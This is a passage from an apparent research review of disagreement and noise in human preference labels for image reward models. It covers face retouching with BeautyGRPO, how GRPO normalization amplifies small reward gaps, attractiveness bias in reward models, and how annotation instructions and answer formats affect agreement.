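To make the noise estimates mentioned earlier, Pan and colleagues reduced ratings to two classes, high and low, and then used Cleanlab, an open-source program that looks for labels that conflict with a classifier's predictions. The classifier predicts each example's label after training on other examples. Cleanlab flags the example if the classifier confidently favours a different label from the recorded one.

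| Dataset | Who judged the answers | Original form of the labels | Examples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | Severity of harm in each answer | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | Score for each answer | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | Score for each answer | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | Choice between two answers | 321,600 | 39.0% |
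| SHP | Reddit users | Votes for competing replies | 355,456 | 47.8% |

Pan and colleagues take these figures as evidence that noise is pervasive and varies widely. But the low figures all come from datasets that rate each answer separately, and the high ones from datasets that record a preference between two answers. This difference in labeling may explain much of the gap, because the classifier sees only one answer at a time.

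Estimates of 39% and 48% are possible even with few bad labels. Suppose that answers' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, that each answer is paired with another at random, and that the better answer always wins. An answer with a quality of 0.6 wins 60% of the time, so the classifier's best prediction is a win. In the other 40% of cases, the answer loses to a better one, and its correct label looks wrong. Averaged over all levels of quality, a quarter of the labels would contradict the best prediction, though none is a mistake. If the two answers in each pair are usually close in quality, the share approaches one half.

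A low estimate of label errors doesn't show that annotators agreed. Cleanlab flagged only 3.6% of HelpSteer, while Zhang and colleagues found that annotators disputed 24% of the pairs in its successor, HelpSteer2. These figures come from different datasets and also measure different things. If three out of five annotators prefer the longer answer and the dataset records a win for it that looks typical, nothing in that record would lead Cleanlab to flag the pair.

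### What we know from images

All the reward model experiments described so far used text. For images, the closest evidence comes from generators trained directly on preferences and from ordinary image classifiers.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Preferences Diverge*, randomly reversed labels in Pick-a-Pic before using them to fine-tune two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL. They scored the results with ImageReward, a reward model trained on human preferences. With 20% of the labels reversed, Stable Diffusion 1.5's score fell from 0.16 to 0.00, losing about half of its gain from training on the original labels. SDXL's score fell from 0.87 to 0.70. They acknowledge that real minority choices, unlike random reversals, depend on factors such as how hard a pair is to judge.

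It also gives a small example of a real dispute. The researchers showed 25 people two Pick-a-Pic illustrations of a girl who used to be a cat, and 18 preferred the one that the dataset records as the loser. The recorded vote may still have been sincere.

*Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports a more reassuring result. Its method, which trains an image generator on the outcomes of comparisons, still outperformed methods based on individual scores when the researchers reversed 10% of the outcomes at random. They chose 10% as roughly typical of human disagreement about images. But if everyone shares one preference and errs 10% of the time, two people disagree on only 18% of pairs. The agreement that Zhu and colleagues report for images from leading generators implies disagreement on about 35%, so the test was probably too mild.

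Image classifiers have a problem similar to the one with reward gaps. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) compared eight models' predictions with labels from many annotators. Of the images that people disagreed on, the models also disagreed on only 21.6% in a set of everyday objects and animals, and on 53.5% in a set of facial expressions, where the training labels were majority votes from several annotators.

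Training on people's actual votes can help when the image is ambiguous. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) found that, on handwritten digits that people read differently, models trained on soft labels matched the spread of human answers better than models trained on the original single labels. A badly written 4 that could be a 9 looks ambiguous, but a well-retouched portrait may contain no clue that people will disagree about it, so the network would have to learn which kinds of edits divide people.

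A developer could test whether a reward model learns this by using the portrait rankings that Wang and colleagues collected, which have 25 votes for every pair of retouches. The developer would train the model on some portraits and compare its predicted probabilities with the vote shares on the others. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) makes this comparison for text, using the average squared difference as the score. On an evenly split pair, sampling error would add only 0.01 to that score with 25 votes, compared with about 0.06 with the four votes per pair in MultiPref.

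## What happens when an image model is trained on the reward?

Yang and colleagues presented BeautyGRPO at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in June 2026. They built a preference dataset, a reward model and a face-retouching editor, so we can follow one system from labels to retouched portraits.

The dataset, FRPref-10K, has 10,000 preference pairs. About 70% of its portraits come from a public collection and the rest from a private one. Three vision-language models, which take images and text as input, scored the retouches on five dimensions: skin smoothing, blemish removal, skin tone and texture, preservation of personal features, and clarity. People then audited the labels, and experts ruled on the cases that needed it.

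A disputed pair shows up as a split vote when people vote first, but when models score first, people see a label to confirm or overturn. If all three models favour light smoothing, an auditor who would have picked the porcelain version may let the label stand, because it isn't plainly wrong. Agreement between three models is also weaker evidence than agreement between three people, since models trained on similar data may have similar preferences. The user study and the supplement give no agreement rate, kappa or vote shares, so we can't tell how many of the 10,000 pairs would divide people. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2026) relied on models even more heavily in *PosterReward*, using the consensus of several to label 70,000 poster preferences.

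The reward model's instructions also decide part of the disagreement about skin smoothing in advance. The model has to check whether the smoothing is moderate and keeps the skin natural, without a plastic look or a complete loss of pores. In one published example, it gives a lightly smoothed portrait an average of 4.6 out of 5 and a strongly smoothed one 2.8. The scoring rules count porcelain skin as a fault even though some people like it, and no vote among raters decided this. Adobe Research's *Teaching an AI Agent to Retouch Photos* describes a more flexible reward model that writes new criteria for each image and instruction.

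Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, in two rounds of supervised fine-tuning and one of reinforcement learning. The resulting reward model writes a comparison of two retouches, scores each on the five dimensions and picks a winner. To check its accuracy, they had 100 people rate retouches on the same dimensions. The reward model predicted these ratings more accurately than general-purpose vision-language models did. But the researchers averaged the ratings across participants first, so the result doesn't show how often the model would predict one person's choice.

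### The trained editor

The editor is FLUX.1 Kontext, a general image-editing model. Yang and colleagues first fine-tuned it on retouching examples, then used reinforcement learning to raise its scores from the reward model.

Ordinary reinforcement learning made the editor worse. Its score on MUSIQ, a model that estimates how people rate photographs, fell from 4.46 to 4.27, and a measure of how well it preserved the sitter's identity fell from 0.973 to 0.882. Yang and colleagues attribute the decline to random noise that builds up while the editor explores different retouches. They instead steer the exploration towards a highly rated retouch of the same portrait, which raised the MUSIQ score to 4.91 and brought identity preservation back up to 0.952. This probably also narrows the range of styles the editor tries, because it uses only one favoured retouch per portrait.

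In the user study, 100 people saw retouches from five systems and picked the one they liked most.

| System | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| BeautyGRPO | 63.25% |
| The same editor before reinforcement learning | 12.00% |
| Nano Banana, Google's general image editor | 9.75% |
| RetouchFormer | 8.50% |
| VRetouchEr | 6.50% |

BeautyGRPO came first in every age and gender group. Averaged over the age groups, 70% of women and 56.5% of men chose it. If the shares were the same for every portrait, two participants would pick the same retouch about 43% of the time, compared with 20% if they chose at random. Variation between portraits could only raise this rate of agreement. But the five systems differ in many ways, so the study doesn't show whether the people who chose another retouch wanted more smoothing, less smoothing or something else.

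### How a tiny difference becomes a large one

BeautyGRPO uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several outputs for the same input. The editor produces eight retouches of a portrait and the reward model scores them. The algorithm then turns each reward R into an advantage:

advantage = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes retouches with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The division keeps updates similar in size even if rewards vary much more for some portraits than for others.

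If four retouches have rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.50, the mean is 0.50 and the standard deviation is about 0.0071, so the advantages are 0, 1.41, −1.41 and 0. Rewards of 0.50, 0.90, 0.10 and 0.50 would give the same advantages. A difference too small to be meaningful can therefore affect training as much as a large one. Some versions, including the one in *Expand and Prune* (2025), add a small constant to the standard deviation to prevent division by zero, but this has little effect unless the rewards are almost identical.

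*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) analyses the problem for text by treating each reward as true quality plus random noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 and true quality within a group has a standard deviation of 0.10, noise accounts for 20% of the variance in rewards. If the standard deviation of true quality is only 0.01, noise accounts for 96%. After the division, both groups have the same influence on training, although the second group's rewards contain almost no information about quality.

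The division also amplifies small, consistent biases. A reward model that always scores smoother skin 0.01 higher would push the editor toward smoother skin whenever the other differences are small.

Disagreement could make this worse, because a reward model that learned the vote shares correctly would give the two sides of a disputed pair similar rewards. Suppose an image-editing model can make only two versions of a portrait and starts by making them equally often. It trains in groups of eight, with a KL divergence penalty of weight 1 for moving away from its starting behaviour. The table shows how often it would end up making the more popular version.

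| Vote for the popular version | Reward gap | Final share without the division | Final share with the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 59% | 91% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 93% | 91% |

The editor's output roughly matches the vote without the division, but with it the editor treats narrow and overwhelming majorities alike. The division isn't the only cause, because maximising a single score also favours the more popular version. If the penalty's weight were 0.1, the editor would make the version with 60% support about 97% of the time even without the division.

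This is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result. It assumes that disputed pairs have small reward gaps, but Zhang and colleagues found that text reward models gave disputed pairs gaps about as large as those for agreed pairs. If image reward models behave the same way, training would push hard towards one side of many disputes whether or not the algorithm divides by the standard deviation.

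### Attempts to prevent it

Researchers have seen training amplify small reward differences and damage a model's images, but they haven't tested whether disagreement between people caused those differences. *Pref-GRPO* calls the amplified differences an "illusory advantage". Training with one reward model produced oversaturated images, and training with another made the images unnaturally dark while their scores kept rising.

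*Neighbor GRPO* (2025) has the closest evidence for portraits. It links near-equal rewards to weak, over-averaged updates that can produce generic average faces. To fix this, it replaces the standard deviation with another measure of spread, which gives more weight to groups where a few outputs stand out. But that measure also grows in proportion to the gaps between rewards, so rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.50 would still have the same effect as 0.50, 0.90, 0.10 and 0.50.

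*Pref-GRPO* replaces scores with win rates. A second model compares every two images in a group, and each image's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. This raised the overall result on the researchers' own benchmark by 5.84%. They argue that comparing two similar images is more reliable than scoring each separately, which may well be true. However, a narrow win counts as much as a clear one. If the comparisons put four retouches in a consistent order, their win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and their advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Both sets of values would be the same whether 51% or 99% of people preferred each retouch to the next.

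*Expand and Prune* keeps only the outputs with the most extreme rewards, for example 12 out of 24, which widens the spread of rewards within a group. But if people like all 24 retouches about equally, the ones it keeps may be those with the largest scoring errors.

A more direct approach is to stop dividing by each group's standard deviation. In *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this and also raise each reward's distance from the group mean to a power greater than 1. If the power is 2, a difference one tenth as large has one hundredth of the effect. They then rescale the advantages across the whole batch, so groups with large differences keep more influence than groups with small ones.

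On GenEval, which tests whether images match their prompts, this method scored higher than DanceGRPO, a standard version of GRPO for images. Both used the same reward models and training settings. The large generator FLUX.1 Dev scored 0.67 with this method and 0.54 with DanceGRPO, while the much smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.53 and 0.51.

If two portraits in a disputed pair get nearly equal rewards, the method would leave the editor's original style mostly unchanged, which seems reasonable. But if the reward model wrongly gives them very different rewards, the method would amplify the error. To find out which happens more often, a developer could train editors with and without the division on portraits with known vote shares, then count how often each editor still produces the minority's preferred style.

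### A taste that annotators share

Annotators can also agree for the wrong reason. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) tested whether people rate images as better when the person in them is more attractive.

The analysis covered rankings from 47 people, who each ranked 20 sets of four faces. Participants believed that AI had generated every face, but half were real photographs. One instruction was to rank by image fidelity or quality, and the other was to rank by aesthetic preference. Afterwards, participants rated how attractive they found each face.

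The main test used only the two real photographs in each set, to reduce differences in image quality. Participants tended to rank the person they found more attractive higher, both when the instruction was about quality (p = 0.0018) and when it was about aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006). The tendency was stronger when the instruction mentioned aesthetics (p = 0.028). These p-values are evidence that the effects exist but don't measure their size. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so their rankings may have influenced their ratings.

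Mannering and colleagues then used the rankings to simulate a leaderboard. Many leaderboards use Elo ratings, which apply the same logistic rule as Bradley–Terry on a different scale. The researchers ran 10,000 simulations of two contests between photographs and AI-generated faces. The AI faces were more attractive by 33.8 points out of 100 in one contest, and the photographs were more attractive by 9.8 points in the other.

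| Instruction | AI faces more attractive | Photographs more attractive |
|---|---|---|
| Image quality | AI ahead by 117 | AI ahead by 3 |
| Aesthetic preference | AI ahead by 131 | Photographs ahead by 24 |
| Both combined | AI ahead by 124 | Photographs ahead by 12 |

A lead of 124 points corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. The contests show that attractiveness could distort a leaderboard, but not how much it distorts existing ones, because the researchers chose the faces to differ in attractiveness.

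### From rankings to generated faces

To test reward models, Mannering and colleagues edited 100 faces, changing one of 40 attributes at a time, and scored the 16,000 resulting images with the caption "a photo of a face". Attractiveness had the strongest correlation of any attribute with the scores of four reward models: HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64), HPSv3 (0.52) and MPS (0.49). ImageReward's correlation was weaker (0.30), possibly because its annotators' instructions emphasised fidelity over personal taste, though the models differ in other ways too.

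Attractiveness wasn't among the five strongest correlates for two comparison models that hadn't learned from human preferences. One of them was CLIP, which matches images to text and was the starting point for many reward models. This suggests the bias came from the preference data.

An edit that makes a face more attractive could also change the image quality, so the researchers also tested HPSv3 on real photographs. Its scores correlated with attractiveness at 0.35 in two datasets, including the 5,500 faces that Liang and colleagues collected. Attractiveness therefore accounts for about 12% of the variation in scores, a modest share but enough for a generator to exploit.

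Fine-tuning two image models on these rewards biased them towards faces that were more attractive, younger and more often female. In another test, the researchers asked for "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted the generator's starting noise to raise the HPSv2.1 score. The average attractiveness of the results, rated from 0 to 1 by a separate model, rose from 0.15 to 0.87 for the generator PixArt-α and from 0.49 to 0.69 for SDXL-Turbo. The rating model matched only 81% of human yes-or-no labels in a validation set, but a change from 0.15 to 0.87 is hard to explain as measurement error.

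Disagreement about smoothing lowers the annotators' agreement rate, but this bias raises it if they all favour better-looking people, which makes the labels seem more reliable.

The two can overlap, because people partly disagree about who is attractive. The participants' rankings followed their own ratings of attractiveness, which include private taste. A reward model trained on pooled labels would mostly learn the part of taste that people share.

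In a retouching dataset, the sitter's natural attractiveness cancels out, but an edit can still win by slimming the jaw or making the sitter look younger. Whether that counts as bias depends on the request, since many customers want retouching to make them more attractive.

Mannering and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by adjusting each score for the face's predicted attractiveness. This reduced the correlation from 0.33 to 0.09 for HPSv3 and images from Stable Diffusion 3.5. The correction relies on one model's estimate of attractiveness, so it can correct for a shared standard of beauty but not for an individual annotator's.

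### When the user asks for something else

A reward model might reasonably favour conventional beauty when the user hasn't expressed a preference. *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied cases where the user explicitly asks for the opposite.

They took 300 ordinary image descriptions and had a language model rewrite them to request qualities that people usually dislike, such as poor lighting or clashing colours. Image generators produced one image from each original description and one from each rewritten version. A large vision-language model then judged which of the two images better matched the rewritten request, and its judgments agreed well with people's (quadratic weighted kappa of 0.80). The last column of the table shows how often each model in the table gave the higher score to the image that the vision-language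 model chose. The middle column repeats the correlations that Mannering and colleagues found.

| Model | Correlation with attractiveness | Chose the image that fit the request |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 56.5% |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 85.1% |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 38.1% |
| MPS | 0.49 | 70.6% |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 76.2% |
| CLIP, not trained on preferences | At most 0.27 | 91.3% |

CLIP did better than all five reward models, which suggests that the requests weren't too difficult to understand. PickScore usually chose the right image despite its strong correlation with attractiveness, so a bias towards attractive faces doesn't necessarily make a reward model ignore requests. HPSv3, however, did worse than guessing. Guo and colleagues note that its developers used only pairs on which annotators agreed very strongly, which may have removed unconventional tastes from the training data. The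 comparison can't establish that this filtering caused the poor result, because HPSv3 also differs from the others in its design and images.

A test with faces had a similar result. The researchers generated images of happy people and edited them to look angry, fearful or sad. When the caption described the negative emotion, HPSv3 scored the matching image higher only 19% of the time for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP, another image-text model without preference training, did so 96%, 79% and 95% of the time.

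HPSv3 also gave conventional images higher scores than real photographs. Guo and colleagues collected 2,928 photographs with deliberate effects such as blur or film grain, and generated a clean image of the same subject for each. Although the captions specified the effects, HPSv3 scored the clean images 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15.

Generators trained on such rewards can also become less responsive to requests. A version of FLUX trained with DanceGRPO, using HPSv2.1 and CLIP as rewards, followed requests for negative emotions less well than the original model but requests for happy ones slightly better. FLUX Krea followed the unconventional requests best among the FLUX models tested. Its developers had aligned it with their own team's taste instead of a general standard.

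No published rebuttal seems to have appeared, but Guo and colleagues respond to two objections themselves. The first is that the requested qualities are technical flaws, not artistic choices. They reply that only lack of clarity might count as a flaw, and that photographers often use blur deliberately. The second is that pleasing most people is a practical default. They accept such a default, but argue that a system should still follow explicit requests. They also note that Nano Banana and GPT-Image can produce both conventional and deliberately unattractive images, so developers don't have to choose between the two.

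## Which instructions and answer formats make labels more consistent?

BeautyGRPO's scoring rules listed porcelain skin as a fault before anyone had judged a portrait. A developer can make such decisions openly in the annotators' instructions or leave them to each annotator. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2022) calls these approaches prescriptive and descriptive. Prescriptive instructions set one standard, which annotators apply whether or not they agree with it. Descriptive instructions ask annotators for their own views, so the labels work like survey responses.

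For two retouches of a portrait, a descriptive instruction could be "Which version do you personally like better?" A prescriptive one could be "Which version follows our guidelines better?", with guidelines such as these:

- Remove spots and stray hairs.
- Keep moles, scars and freckles unless the client wants them removed.
- Leave pores visible at full size.
- Don't change the shape of the face.

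For an annotator who loves porcelain skin, the correct label is the strongly smoothed version under the descriptive instruction and the lightly smoothed version under the prescriptive one.

The choice of instruction also affects what a split vote means. With guidelines, a split means that someone misapplied a rule or that the rule is unclear, and the developer can fix either problem. Without them, a split could come from a slip or a real difference in taste. Röttger and colleagues add that when annotators give their own views, kappa can at best measure how subjective the task is, not how well they did it. The common instruction to pick the "better" image doesn't make clear whether annotators should give their own views, and it doesn't give them a consistent standard to apply.

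One study compared three random groups of 20 annotators, who labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instruction | Agreement rate | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

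Detailed guidelines removed about three quarters of the disagreement, while the short definition removed none. Annotators given only the definition disagreed about much the same posts as those who gave their personal views. Telling portrait annotators to "judge by professional standards" would therefore probably change little.

The experiment used text and a yes/no question, so the size of the effect may not carry over to portraits. A rule about moles is easier to write than one about smoothing, although example images at several levels of smoothing might help. Instructions also don't eliminate personal reactions. In the study by Mannering and colleagues, people ranked attractive faces higher even when told to judge image quality. Higher agreement also doesn't make the standard a good one. Röttger and colleagues warn that a single standard can leave out minority views if the people who hold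 them have no part in writing it.

### Five ways to answer

Even with clear instructions, annotators will find some pairs hard to call. The answer format determines what the dataset records for those pairs.

| Format | Question | Result when two retouches are nearly equal |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | A or B? | Annotators guess, and the guesses look like preferences |
| Choice with ties | A, B or no difference? | Many guesses become ties, but some people declare ties more readily than others |
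| Graded strength | Is the winner slightly or much better? | "Slightly" marks a close call, but the winner may still be a guess |
| Scores | How good is each version, from 1 to 4? | A small difference disappears or becomes a full point |
| Yes/no check | Is each version acceptable? | Both usually get the same answer, so neither wins |

A tie option can make labels look less consistent while making them more useful. Suppose an annotator's impression of the difference in quality between responses A and B is the true difference plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. When ties are allowed, the annotator chooses one whenever the impression is within 0.5 of zero.

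| True difference | Format | Two annotators give the same answer | They choose opposite winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Forced choice | 50% | 50% |
| 0 | With ties | 34% | 19% |
| 1 | Forced choice | 73% | 27% |
| 1 | With ties | 54% | 9% |

The agreement rate falls because annotators now have three answers to match instead of two. But more than half of the contradictions disappear, so the reward model gets fewer conflicting labels about which response is better.

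How the developer handles ties also affects the reward gap. When the true difference is 1, forced choices would give A 84% of the votes and a best-fitting reward gap of 1.67. If the developer offers ties and then discards them, A gets 91% of the remaining votes and the gap grows to 2.34. Counting each tie as half a vote for each side gives a gap of 1.47, which is closer to the forced-choice result.

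Letting annotators choose a tie reduces disagreement caused by guessing, but not disagreement caused by firm differences in taste. If one annotator strongly prefers faces with visible pores and another strongly prefers smooth skin, neither will choose a tie, and they will still disagree.

Sheng, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *CropReward*, used ties in a large study of photo cropping, in which half of the 1,019 photographs were portraits. For each photograph, annotators compared 14 crops and the uncropped original in pairs, choosing one image or calling them equivalent. To turn the answers into scores, the researchers used the Davidson extension of the Bradley–Terry model, an existing method that allows for ties. If A and B have scores u(A) and u(B), the chances of "A", "B" and "equivalent" are in the proportions

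exp(u(A)) : exp(u(B)) : 2ν · exp((u(A) + u(B))/2),

where ν controls how common ties are. When the scores are equal, the chance of a tie is ν/(1 + ν).

An annotator who prefers A to B may dislike both, and a relative label doesn't show this. Including the original photograph in the comparison solves the problem. Sheng and colleagues fixed the original's score at zero, so a positive score means the crop improved the photograph. Even the best cropping methods sometimes produced crops with negative scores. A retouching study could include the unretouched portrait in the same way.

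Graded answers show how strong a preference is, but they also reflect annotators' personal habits. In the app-screen study by Peng and colleagues, one annotator almost never used the "much better" labels and another nearly always did. Annotators can also use scores differently. If one gives the two retouches 4 and 3 and another gives them 3 and 2, they agree on the winner but not on either score. A developer who cares about winners should therefore measure agreement on the order of the scores as well as on the scores.

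### Pass or fail

A developer can also avoid comparisons altogether. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had annotators watch one AI-generated video at a time and pass or fail it on one of three qualities: whether people and objects were free of deformities, whether the motion was physically plausible, or whether the video matched its prompt. They argue that comparing two similar videos forces annotators to guess, while a five-point scale leads to disputes about the middle scores.

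A Bradley–Terry model still needs pairs, so the team built them from the single labels. Every video that passed counts as better than every video that failed, even if the two came from different prompts. Three passes and two fails yield six pairs with a winner. The team labelled 250,000 videos for training and drew 350,000 such pairs at random. Mixing prompts barely changed the reward model's accuracy. On the two flaw-related qualities, accuracy was 76.7% with mixed prompts and 76.8% with matched ones on held-out videos, and 79.5% and 79.2% on videos from newer generators.

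Mixing would be riskier for portraits, because the sitter's natural looks no longer cancel out when a pair combines a pass from one portrait with a fail from another. If annotators are more lenient towards attractive sitters, the reward model could learn to reward the sitter's looks instead of the retouch. A video that an annotator wrongly fails will also be the rejected option in every mixed pair it appears in.

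To compare the formats, Lian and colleagues had five annotators label a sample of videos in both. The chance rates in the table follow from the other figures.

| Task | Agreement rate | Chance rate | Fleiss' kappa | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail one video | 77.3% | 55% | 0.493 | 0.494 |
| Compare two videos | 54.7% | 30% | 0.349 | 0.352 |

The gap of 23 percentage points in raw agreement is misleading, because pass/fail annotators would agree much more often by chance. Kappa is a fairer measure because it corrects for chance agreement, and it also favours pass/fail, by 0.14. The comparison task seems to have had at least four possible answers, since its chance rate was 30% and the minimum with three answers is about 33%.

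Chance could explain much of that difference. When every annotator labels every item, alpha exceeds kappa by (1 − κ)/N, where N is the total number of labels, so the published figures imply samples of only about 75 videos and 60 pairs. With samples of that size, the standard error of the difference is roughly 0.08. The pass/fail annotators also had written criteria for each kind of flaw, and Röttger and colleagues' experiment suggests that detailed criteria can raise agreement by themselves.

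Pass/fail labels avoid some disagreements by not recording the preferences behind them. Suppose annotators are judging how much portraits have been smoothed, and the most they will accept ranges from 50 to 70 on a scale of 100. They all pass a portrait with a level of 30 and fail one with a level of 90, but they disagree about one with a level of 60. If they compared portraits at levels 30 and 40, they might disagree about which is better, but under pass/fail they pass both. The labels are consistent, but the reward model can't learn from them which of those two portraits people prefer.

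### When two passes count as a tie

Lian and colleagues also added 150,000 pairs in which both videos had passed, and gave each a training target of 0.5. The loss for such a pair is lowest when both videos have the same reward. Without these pairs, nothing directly stops the reward model from giving one good video a far higher reward than another because of an irrelevant feature. A video generator can then learn to exploit that feature.

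They trained reward models with and without the ties, then used each to train the same video generator. They scored the generator's output with two automatic measures, one for how realistic the people looked and one for motion quality.

| Training pairs | Reward model accuracy | Realism of people | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator before this training | – | 0.843 | −0.098 |
| Pass against fail | 77.6% | 0.869 | 0.172 |
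| The same, plus ties between passes | 78.3% | 0.900 | 0.330 |
| The same, plus ties between fails | 77.8% | 0.870 | 0.069 |

Ties between passing videos hardly changed the reward model's accuracy but noticeably improved the generator. Adding ties between failed videos removed most of that benefit, although that version also used a different formula for ties. The researchers' explanation is that one failed video may be much worse than another, so calling them equal gives the model false information.

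The same objection can apply to passes. Lian and colleagues suggest counting two outputs that both pass as a tie only if passing means they are equally good or differ negligibly, not just that both cleared a threshold. For portraits, "no half-erased eyebrow" meets this condition, but "acceptable smoothing" doesn't. Smoothing levels of 30 and 40 could both pass, and treating them as tied would teach the model that nobody cares about the difference.

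Lian and colleagues' model beat several existing ones at detecting flaws, scoring 80.1% on videos from newer generators, compared with 71.6% for the runner-up. This doesn't show that pass/fail labels produce a better reward model than comparisons do, because the models also differ in design and data. The test labels also came from judging single videos, which suits a model trained that way. A fair test would train the same network on both kinds of label for the same videos.

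Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *GEditBench v2*, found that all four AI models they tested matched human labels for image edits better when comparing two edits than when scoring each one separately. Lian and colleagues measured how well people agree with one another, so the two results don't contradict each other. People may agree more about flaws in single images, while AI models predict people's preferences better from pairs.

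### Two figures that aren't comparable

Lian and colleagues support their case with two earlier results. He, Jiang and colleagues' *VideoScore* (2024) used multi-level scores for videos and had a Fleiss' kappa below 0.1 in one of its trials. Xu, Huang and colleagues' *VisionReward* (2024) used yes/no checklists and reached about 89% agreement. These figures aren't directly comparable, because kappa corrects for chance agreement and the 89% doesn't. If annotators answered "yes" half the time, 89% agreement would mean a kappa of 0.78. If they answered "yes" 90% of the time, kappa would be 0.39, and at 94% it would be close to zero. Answers are often this lopsided on checklists of rare flaws.

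Fleiss' kappa also counts scores that are close but not equal as full disagreements, while the ordinal version of Krippendorff's alpha counts them as smaller disagreements than scores that are far apart. This difference matters for the EditReward dataset of Wu and colleagues, in which experts gave each edited image two scores from 1 to 4, one for following the instruction and one for visual quality.

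| Labels | Measure | Following the instruction | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Fleiss' kappa | 0.416 | 0.320 |
| Training data | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.676 | 0.572 |
| Benchmark | Fleiss' kappa | 0.396 | 0.316 |
| Benchmark | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.662 | 0.611 |

Many of the disagreements were evidently between scores that were close together. A low Fleiss' kappa on a rating scale therefore doesn't prove that the scores are useless, and the VideoScore annotators may have agreed more than their figure suggests.

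### A written rubric

Wu and colleagues wrote a description of every score. An edit scores 4 for instruction following if it does everything requested and nothing else, 3 if it misses a small detail, 2 if it carries out only part of the request or noticeably alters other areas, and 1 if it fails completely. If the request is to soften the shadows under the eyes, an edit that also slims the nose loses marks. For visual quality, an edit scores 4 if the image is flawless and appealing, 3 if it has small imperfections visible on close inspection, 2 if it has obvious flaws, and 1 if it is unusable.

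The researchers revised the rubric after pilot studies, trained the annotators with reference examples, and cross-checked random samples during labeling. Only one expert scored each image in the training data, so the agreement figures for that set presumably come from the cross-checks. Three experts scored each image in the benchmark. The researchers report no agreement figures from before the annotators were trained, so we can't tell how much training them helped.

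Experts agreed more about whether an edit followed the instruction than about its visual quality, on both measures and in both sets. Wu and colleagues conclude that visual quality is inherently more subjective. That seems likely, but their visual quality score combines physical plausibility, technical flaws and aesthetic appeal. Two experts might notice the same misplaced shadow and differ only in how much they like the image. A separate score for appeal would show whether taste accounts for the lower agreement.

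Developers who collect scores can convert them into preference pairs for training. When Wu and colleagues trained a model to predict the scores directly, it reached 49.6% on a benchmark of human preferences. A model trained on the pairs implied by the scores reached 64.0%.

The separate scores also show why some edits tie, which a single overall score would hide. If two edits tie overall, but one follows the instruction better and the other looks better, Wu and colleagues include the pair twice with opposite winners. A plain Bradley–Terry model would fit these two labels best by giving both edits the same reward, but the dataset would still contain the reason for the tie.

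### Experts who discuss each case

Another way to make labels more consistent is to let annotators talk to each other. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this to build the image-editing benchmark in *EditScore*. Two experts looked at five edits of the same image and agreed on a ranking, placing edits of similar quality in the same tier. The researchers then split each ranking into pairs, leaving out pairs of edits from the same tier.

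They also ran a controlled comparison. Four experts ranked a set of samples alone, and eight experts in four random pairs ranked the same samples after discussion. The table shows how often the rankings met the strictest threshold, 100% agreement.

| Judgement | Experts alone | Pairs of experts | Disagreement removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the prompt | 90.3% | 93.3% | 31% |
| Preserving the rest of the image | 82.9% | 95.0% | 71% |
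| Overall quality | 79.1% | 90.3% | 54% |

Discussion requires twice as many experts per judgement and, according to Luo and colleagues, usually takes more time per sample, though they don't say how much more. For the same money, a developer could collect at least two independent votes, which would show where experts disagree.

They attribute the improvement to experts pointing out flaws that a colleague had missed, such as a slightly distorted background. But discussion can also raise agreement by making people conform. Suppose that 80% of experts choose light smoothing and 20% choose strong smoothing. Two experts working alone agree 68% of the time. If the experts instead work in random pairs, and light smoothing prevails whenever the two differ, a pair chooses strong smoothing only when both members favour it. That happens 4% of the time, so two pairs agree 92% of the time.

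After the discussion, the agreement rate is 92% whether the 20% had overlooked a flaw in the strongly smoothed version or simply like smooth skin. If they had overlooked a flaw, the discussion corrected most of their mistakes, but if they like smooth skin, it removed four fifths of the labels that recorded their preference.

The results fit the missed-flaw explanation fairly well, because disagreement fell most for changes to the rest of the image, which a second person can check. But it also fell by more than half for overall quality, which depends more on taste. Luo and colleagues report that a single pair matched the majority 97% to 99.6% of the time, compared with 95% to 98% for a single expert. This can't settle the question, because the majority comes from the same labels and would also shift if discussion pushed every pair towards conventional taste.

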